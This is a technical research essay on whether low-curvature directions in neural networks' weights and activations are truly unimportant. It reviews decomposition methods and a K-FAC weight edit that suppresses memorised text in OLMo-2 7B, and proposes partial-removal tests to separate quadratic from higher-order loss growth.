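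Scherlis and Belrose call this surprising, and suggest that the locally flattest directions may be slightly misaligned with the longest ones. Higher-order terms would have this effect, because they would make the loss reach the cutoff sooner than it would from the low curvature alone. Of all the evidence from random directions, this result comes closest to showing that curvature doesn't reliably predict distance in flat directions. But they do not know why the diagonal does better, and they report no loss curves along single eigenvectors, so the result doesn't establish the order at which the loss grows.

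Moving along some directions in these networks did not change the loss at all. Several pixels in the digit images were always blank, so the weights on those pixels could change without limit. This gave the low-loss region infinite volume, which is why Scherlis and Belrose introduced the bell-curve weighting.

### Plateaus in activations

Plateaus also appear when researchers change a model's activations rather than its weights. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) rotated activation vectors early in GPT-2 small, at the last position in a text. Rotating a real activation vector towards a random one, without changing its length, had little effect on the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When the rotation started from an artificial vector with similar statistics, the output changed immediately.

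The comparison with the artificial vectors matters because a Kullback–Leibler divergence always starts out flat. Even a quadratic curve reaches only a sixteenth of its final height a quarter of the way along. The artificial vectors were measured the same way and showed no plateau, so the measure alone can't explain the plateau. Heimersheim proposes that the network suppresses small errors, which it would need to do if it stores many features in overlapping directions, but also allows for a simpler explanation, that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations unlike those it normally produces.

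Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the activations after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's values to another's and measured how far the final activations moved. Between similar prompts, such as two that differ only in whether they end with "mist" or "dust", the distance grew almost linearly, so its square, which corresponds to the behavioural loss, grew almost quadratically. Between dissimilar prompts, the distance stayed small, jumped near the middle of the line, and then levelled off.

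The jumps grew sharper with training and with model size, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour in several model families, but not in Gemma. A path between dissimilar prompts seemed to cross only one boundary, but hundreds or thousands of gating units changed sign along it, so a single unit switching on is unlikely to explain the jumps.

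Neither study reports an order of vanishing, and a curve with a sudden jump need not have a constant log-log slope. For example, a logistic curve centred halfway between the prompts, with a steepness of 20, has the right shape. Measured from its starting value, its slope is about 1.2 between distances of 0.01 and 0.02, 3.1 between 0.1 and 0.2, and 5.6 between 0.2 and 0.4. Squaring doubles these slopes, so the loss has a small but nonzero quadratic term. It starts out close to quadratic and then rises faster than any of the low powers would predict.

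The reasoning about activations extends easily to weights if an ablation changes only one layer. Changing that layer's matrix by tΔW moves its output by tΔWa(x), so the output follows a straight line for each input. The line's direction and length differ between inputs, so some inputs may reach a boundary early in the ablation and others may never reach one. Averaging the loss over inputs would then turn many separate jumps into one gradual rise, as it does when inputs have different ReLU thresholds.

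## What this means for decompositions based on curvature

A curvature-based decomposition splits a network's weights or activations into parts and treats the parts with little curvature as unimportant. If one of those parts does matter, a method that only describes the network will leave it out of the description, while a method that deletes it will make the network worse. For example, removing the zero-curvature part of the two-weight solution (2, ½) raised the loss by 0.61.

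### The interaction basis

In their 2024 paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues propose the interaction basis, a set of coordinates for the activations in a layer. The method first drops the directions along which the activations don't vary and rescales the rest to equal size. It then computes the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to these activations and drops the directions in which every gradient is zero. The derivation relies on the same approximation as K-FAC.

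*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, tests a version that needs less compute because it uses gradients to the next layer instead of to the final output. The method works backwards from the last layer, so it keeps a direction only if it affects something already kept in the next layer.

Dropping a direction with no variation is safe on the dataset, because the weights that read it are free to vary. It is riskier to drop a direction on the grounds that its gradients vanish, since the activations vary along it and dropping it replaces them all with their mean, which is a finite change.

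The method is partly protected against this risk because it collects gradients on many inputs, each at its own activations. For example, suppose a and b in the redundancy formula a + b − ab are both 1 when a feature is present and both 0 when it is absent. Both gradients are then 0 when the feature is present and 1 when it is absent, so their average over inputs is not zero and the basis keeps the feature. More generally, the effect of moving an activation to its mean is the integral of the gradient along the way. If the data fill that range and the gradient is zero throughout, the output cannot change.

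The protection fails when the data include no values where the gradient is large. Suppose the next layer computes tanh(10z) and z is always either −1 or 1. The gradient at both values is about 0.00000008, so the method drops z, and the output becomes 0 on every input instead of −1 or 1. If one input in a thousand had z near 0, where the gradient is 10, the mean squared gradient would be about 0.1 and the method would probably keep z. The cause here is saturation, but a similar gap in the data could make the method drop a direction with quartic growth.

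To test the basis, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated the strength of each connection between directions in neighbouring layers. They then removed connections together, weakest first, until performance fell below a threshold. They estimated strength with integrated gradients, which average the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. For the function a + b − ab at a = b = 1, the gradient at the actual values is zero, but the average along this path is ½ for each component, so each gets half the credit. For ReLU and GELU layers they used only the gradient at the actual values, which is exact for ReLU and which they found to be a good approximation for GELU.

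The local interaction basis worked fairly well on small networks. In the middle layer of five transformers trained on modular addition, it found 3 directions that seemed irrelevant to later layers, compared with about 14 for ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), which is based only on variation. In five small image classifiers, the local interaction basis always needed fewer connections than PCA to preserve accuracy. It also isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network.

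The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections with a loss increase below 0.1, but PCA did nearly as well, and the new directions were no easier to interpret. The researchers suspect that language models store more features than a layer has dimensions, in which case no ordinary basis could separate them. This explanation does not involve higher-order terms.

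The test could not have isolated such terms anyway. A connection with a small estimated strength but a large effect when removed would come early in the removal order and stop the removal there. The network would then seem to need more connections than it does, and the same would happen if its features did not fit the basis.

### Local loss landscape decomposition

A related method uses gradients instead of curvature. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, pair each input with the network's output on another, randomly chosen input. They compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the distance between the network's output on the first input and the paired output. This gradient is usually nonzero because the two outputs differ, whereas the gradient of the behavioural loss is zero at the trained weights.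 The method then learns directions in weight space, called subnetworks, such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any pair.

For squared distance, the slope along a displacement δ is

2(f(x; θ) − y) · J(x)δ

In a degenerate direction of the behavioural loss, J(x)δ is zero on every input, so this slope is zero for every pair. Using random reference outputs, which Chrisman and colleagues hope will average out the effects of an irregular loss landscape, cannot help here, because the choice of y only changes the factor that multiplies J(x)δ. The gradients have no component along the direction, whether the loss is constant along it or grows quartically, so nothing in them would lead the method to include the direction in a subnetwork. Because the subnetworks don't have to add up to the trained weights, a mechanism of this kind would be missing from the decomposition.

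The reconstruction error would not show that a mechanism is missing, because it measures how much of the gradients the chosen subnetworks fail to rebuild, and the missing mechanism contributes nothing to those gradients. Where Chrisman and colleagues report this error, it was 6.4% to 32% in toy models and 40% in one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories.

The hardest test of whether local slopes predict the effect of larger steps used a GELU network with four hidden layers, trained to square each of five inputs. Moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the output that subnetwork computes. With large enough steps, other outputs also began to change, but much less. When the weights were moved along two subnetworks at once, each output responded mostly to its own subnetwork.

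These results are relevant to flat directions because most inputs in the toy data have only a few active features. On an input where the third feature is zero, the subnetwork for that feature has almost no local effect. The tests show that it has little effect over larger steps either, which supports the method's assumption for this network. But the method finds only directions with a strong slope on some inputs, so the experiment did not test directions that are flat on all inputs. For the language model, Chrisman and colleagues identified the affected outputs from gradients at the trained weights, not from finite steps.

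They acknowledge that local attribution may fail for some circuits. They suggest that it works as well as it does because large networks have more weights than they need, and so have wide regions of low loss. If so, a training method that packs mechanisms more tightly could make local attribution less reliable.

### Deleting low-curvature weights from a language model

The edit by Merullo and colleagues is a more direct test, because it deletes weights. They worked with OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data are public, and computed the two K-FAC matrices for a layer from about 20 million tokens of text. Let uᵢ and σᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the gradient matrix, and vⱼ and μⱼ those of the activation matrix. The layer's weight matrix W is then a sum of simple components:

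W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ,  with  Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Each component reads one activation direction, vⱼ, and writes to one output direction, uᵢ. Its K-FAC curvature is σᵢμⱼ, and its coefficient, Cᵢⱼ, is the amount of the component that W contains. They sorted the components by curvature, kept the top ones that together held 60% of the total, and set the other coefficients to zero. They did this to the gate and up projection matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25.

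| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall of training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Verbatim recall of historical quotes | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the increase from 19.04 to 22.84 corresponds to a rise in loss of 0.18. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning, 74% to 86% on questions answered from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

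Weights with low average curvature turned out to matter a great deal for particular abilities. This is a good reason not to equate low curvature with unimportance, but it doesn't show whether the quadratic prediction failed.

### What the quadratic term predicts for this edit

The prediction follows from the K-FAC matrices. Write a for the activations entering the layer and q for the gradient that arrives at its output during backpropagation, with outputs sampled from the model. For a change ΔW, the quadratic prediction is

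½⟨(qᵀΔW a)²⟩

Removing a set R of components gives ΔW = −Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, with the sum over R. The expression in brackets then becomes a sum of terms Cᵢⱼ(q·uᵢ)(a·vⱼ), apart from the sign. K-FAC averages the gradient part and the activation part separately. The square of q·uᵢ averages to σᵢ, the square of a·vⱼ averages to μⱼ, and the products of different eigenvectors' parts average to zero. What remains is

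predicted loss increase = ½ Σ σᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ²,  summed over R

The ranking uses the curvature σᵢμⱼ but leaves out the coefficient Cᵢⱼ. The quadratic term predicts that removing a component with curvature 0.01 and coefficient 10 increases the loss by 0.5, while removing one with curvature 1 and coefficient 0.1 increases it by 0.005. The edit would remove the first component before the second, although the first has 100 times the predicted loss increase. Optimal Brain Damage avoids this by including the squared weight in its saliency.

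Together, the removed components hold up to 40% of the curvature, so they aren't collectively flat. Suppose a matrix has a million components, of which the top 1,000 hold 60% of the curvature. Each of the other 999,000 then has, on average, about 1,500 times less curvature than a kept one. But if all the coefficients are equal, the predicted loss increase from removing those 999,000 is still 40% of that from removing the whole matrix. Many small predicted increases can add up to a large one, so damage from this edit doesn't by itself contradict the quadratic prediction.

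The total for the edit is the sum over all six matrices, which ignores interactions between them. For example, each block multiplies the up projection's output by a function of the gate projection's output. If both factors are 1 and an edit halves each, their product falls from 1 to 0.25, a squared error of 0.5625. Adding the separate quadratic terms for the two factors gives 0.5, and the full quadratic term, which includes their interaction, gives 1, so neither is exact.

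Quartic growth along a curved set of minima is less of a concern here than in the two-weight network. Moving along such a set usually means changing two matrices in opposite ways, but K-FAC treats each matrix separately, so none of its components follows such a direction. Quartic growth within a single matrix would have to come from gaps in the gradients or from redundancy in later layers.

### Why the results fit several explanations

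Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorised example has high curvature. To explain their results, Merullo and colleagues argue that averaging over a dataset makes the directions for memorised text look flat, because each memorised example depends on its own directions, while the model uses general mechanisms for many inputs.

This is enough to produce the observed pattern, even without higher-order terms. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic on every input. One direction has curvature 1,000 on one input in a million and zero on the rest, while another has curvature 1 on every input, so their average curvatures are 0.001 and 1. Removing a component of length 1 along the first direction raises the average loss by only 0.0005, but raises the loss on that one input by 500.

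The paper describes the sharp directions as largely cancelling in the average. "Diluted" is more accurate, because the curvature that K-FAC estimates is never negative on any input and so cannot cancel. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language summary of the work by the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and infers from a direction's flatness that changing the weights in that direction affects the loss on very few examples. This inference is safe only if the loss stays quadratic. A quartic direction can be flat on every example, yet removing a large component along it can still raise the loss on all of them.

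K-FAC's approximation may add to the dilution. Suppose q·uᵢ and a·vⱼ both equal 1 on the fraction p of inputs where a mechanism is active, and both equal 0 on the rest. The true curvature is p, but K-FAC multiplies two separate averages and gets p². For a mechanism used on one input in a thousand, K-FAC's estimate is a thousand times too low. This error is likely for memorised text, because the activations that respond to a passage and the gradients that depend on it would be large on the same few inputs.

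Saturation could also lower the measured curvature. The model reproduced each memorised passage for 48 tokens in a row, so it was probably very confident about most of those tokens. When a model is that confident, the quadratic prediction can be far too low even without any degeneracy in the weights.

Merullo and colleagues chose the layers and the 60% threshold by searching for settings that suppressed memorised text while preserving general performance. The results therefore show that some low-curvature weights support memorisation, but not that such weights do so throughout the network. Removing the smallest singular components from layer 21, without using curvature, cut recall of training text to 3.0% and raised perplexity to 22.49. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the singular components may happen to align with curvature, but they did not test this directly.

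The average training loss is also a poor measure of how much behaviour changed. In a parallel experiment, the researchers trained an image classifier with wrong labels on 10% of its images. After a similar edit, the classifier gave the wrong label it had learned for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edit changed many outputs, yet a measure based on correct answers would show an improvement.

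### A comparison that could separate the explanations

The published results give the damage from the complete edit. To find out whether higher-order growth contributed, a researcher would also need the damage predicted from curvature and the damage from partial edits. All three should be computed on the same text, whereas Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on a sample of training data and perplexity on a different collection.

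The removed parts of the six matrices form one displacement δ. Forward-mode differentiation can compute J(x)δ, the first-order change in the model's output scores, for one input in a single pass without building the Hessian. If the behavioural loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, its exact quadratic term is half the probability-weighted variance of these score changes, using the model's original probabilities. Comparing this term with ½ Σ σᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² shows how much of any error comes from K-FAC and its neglect of interactions between matrices.

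The next step is to apply a fraction t of the edit, such as 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, and divide each measured divergence by t². The quotient stays constant if the loss is quadratic and quadruples each time t doubles if the loss is quartic. The inputs should include both memorised passages and ordinary text. Each input should be measured separately, because averaging over inputs with different thresholds can produce what looks like a quartic curve.

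| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Divergence ÷ t² is constant and matches the exact term, but the K-FAC sum is too low | K-FAC's approximation |
| Divergence ÷ t² is constant, and is large on memorised text but small elsewhere | Averaging over inputs |
| Divergence ÷ t² rises with t, but the squared change in scores ÷ t² is constant | Confident predictions |
| Both ratios rise with t on single inputs, starting from almost zero | Higher-order growth or a threshold |

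Several of these could be true at once. The full edit would also be a poor test for the last result, because components with 40% of the curvature probably have a sizeable quadratic term that would hide a quartic one at short distances. An edit restricted to the flattest components, with perhaps 1% of the curvature, would be better. Estimates of the smallest eigenvalues are unreliable, as Merullo and colleagues warn, so the choice of components would still be partly arbitrary, but the exact quadratic term for the chosen δ would be correct.

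### Decompositions that test finite removals

Another family of methods judges components by removing them. An early version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used gradients to estimate which components mattered most for each input, then ran the network with only those components. The gradient step would miss redundant components whose first-order effects are zero. The output would then be wrong because all of them were missing, but the forward pass would not show which one to restore. The paper used gradients because an exact answer would require a forward pass for every combination of components, which is more than a million passes for only 20 components.

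The 2026 method by Bushnaq and colleagues, developed at Goodfire, relies on removals instead. It splits the model's weight matrices into 38,912 simple components, about 10,000 of which end up being used. A second network estimates how important each component is for each input and position, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method may then multiply a component by any number between its importance and 1, so it can remove a component with importance 0 but must leave one with importance 1 intact.

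Bushnaq and colleagues require that any combination of partial removals of the unimportant components leave the output almost unchanged. Removing all of these components at once would be too weak a test, because two of them might have opposite effects that cancel when both are missing, even though removing either alone would change the output. The requirement covers a whole region of weight space, so it does not depend on curvature at the trained weights.

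Decomposition methods that ablate components together can't test every combination, so they sample some at random and search for the most damaging ones by gradient ascent. Random sampling is not enough when components are redundant. If the fraction kept of each of n redundant components is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the loss (1 − a₁)² ⋯ (1 − a_n)² averages 1/3ⁿ. That is 0.11 for two components but only 0.004 for five, compared with 1 for removing them all. Gradient ascent can find that combination, provided it doesn't start from the intact network, where every gradient is zero.

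The divergence from the original output grew from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320 steps. The components that the method marks as unimportant are therefore safe to remove in most combinations, but not all.

Many small linear effects can combine to produce this failure, so it is not evidence of higher-order growth. On average, the model needs about 205 components at each position, which leaves roughly 9,800 that the search may alter. If removing each of these shifted the same output by 0.01 in the same direction, the squared errors from removing them one at a time would total about 1. Removing them all together would shift the output by 98, giving a squared error of about 9,600, which the quadratic term would predict exactly. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every possible attack, but how much robustness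 to require remains a matter of judgement.

Redundancy also makes importance ambiguous. In a + b − ab, giving a an importance of 1 and b an importance of 0 meets the method's requirement, and so does the reverse. Either assignment correctly shows that one component is enough, but not that the other would compensate if that one were missing. A researcher planning to remove the component with importance 1 would need to know this.

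Compute is another obstacle, because the method needs repeated forward passes through altered networks, and the model in this study had only 67 million parameters. Curvature still requires much less compute for a first look at a large model.

### Using curvature to choose what to test

Components with a low predicted increase in loss should be tested before they are discarded. The prediction should include the component's size as well as its curvature, and for a short list of candidates, J(x)δ gives a more reliable estimate than K-FAC. Some components with a high predicted increase are also worth testing, since the quadratic term can overestimate damage too. A control set of random components with the same total length shows whether using curvature helped.

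The measure of damage should be the behavioural loss on each input. An average can hide the complete loss of an ability that few inputs need, such as reciting memorised passages or solving arithmetic problems. The test data should therefore include rare but important tasks, and the results should include the losses on the worst-affected inputs as well as the mean.

Researchers should remove candidates jointly as well as singly. Testing 1,000 candidates in pairs takes 499,500 runs and would still miss a group of three redundant components. Removing all the candidates at once takes one run and reveals any redundancy entirely among them, unless other effects cancel it. Removing random subsets as well guards against such cancellation. The subsets should be large, because one that includes each candidate with probability 0.9 contains all five members of a redundant group 59% of the time, compared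 with 3% at probability 0.5. If a joint removal does unexpected damage, researchers can narrow down the cause by splitting the set and testing the parts. To test a candidate that might be a backup, they should remove the primary component first, then the candidate.

Finally, the test has to remove as much of the component as the intended edit will. Suppose removing a fraction t of a component raises the loss by t⁴. Removing 10% raises it by 0.0001, from which a quadratic extrapolation predicts an increase of 0.01 for full removal. The actual increase is 1, which is 100 times larger. Measuring the increase at several fractions shows whether it is quadratic over that range. If the increase divided by t² changes with t, only a measurement at full removal can justify discarding the component, and only for the combination of components removed in that run.
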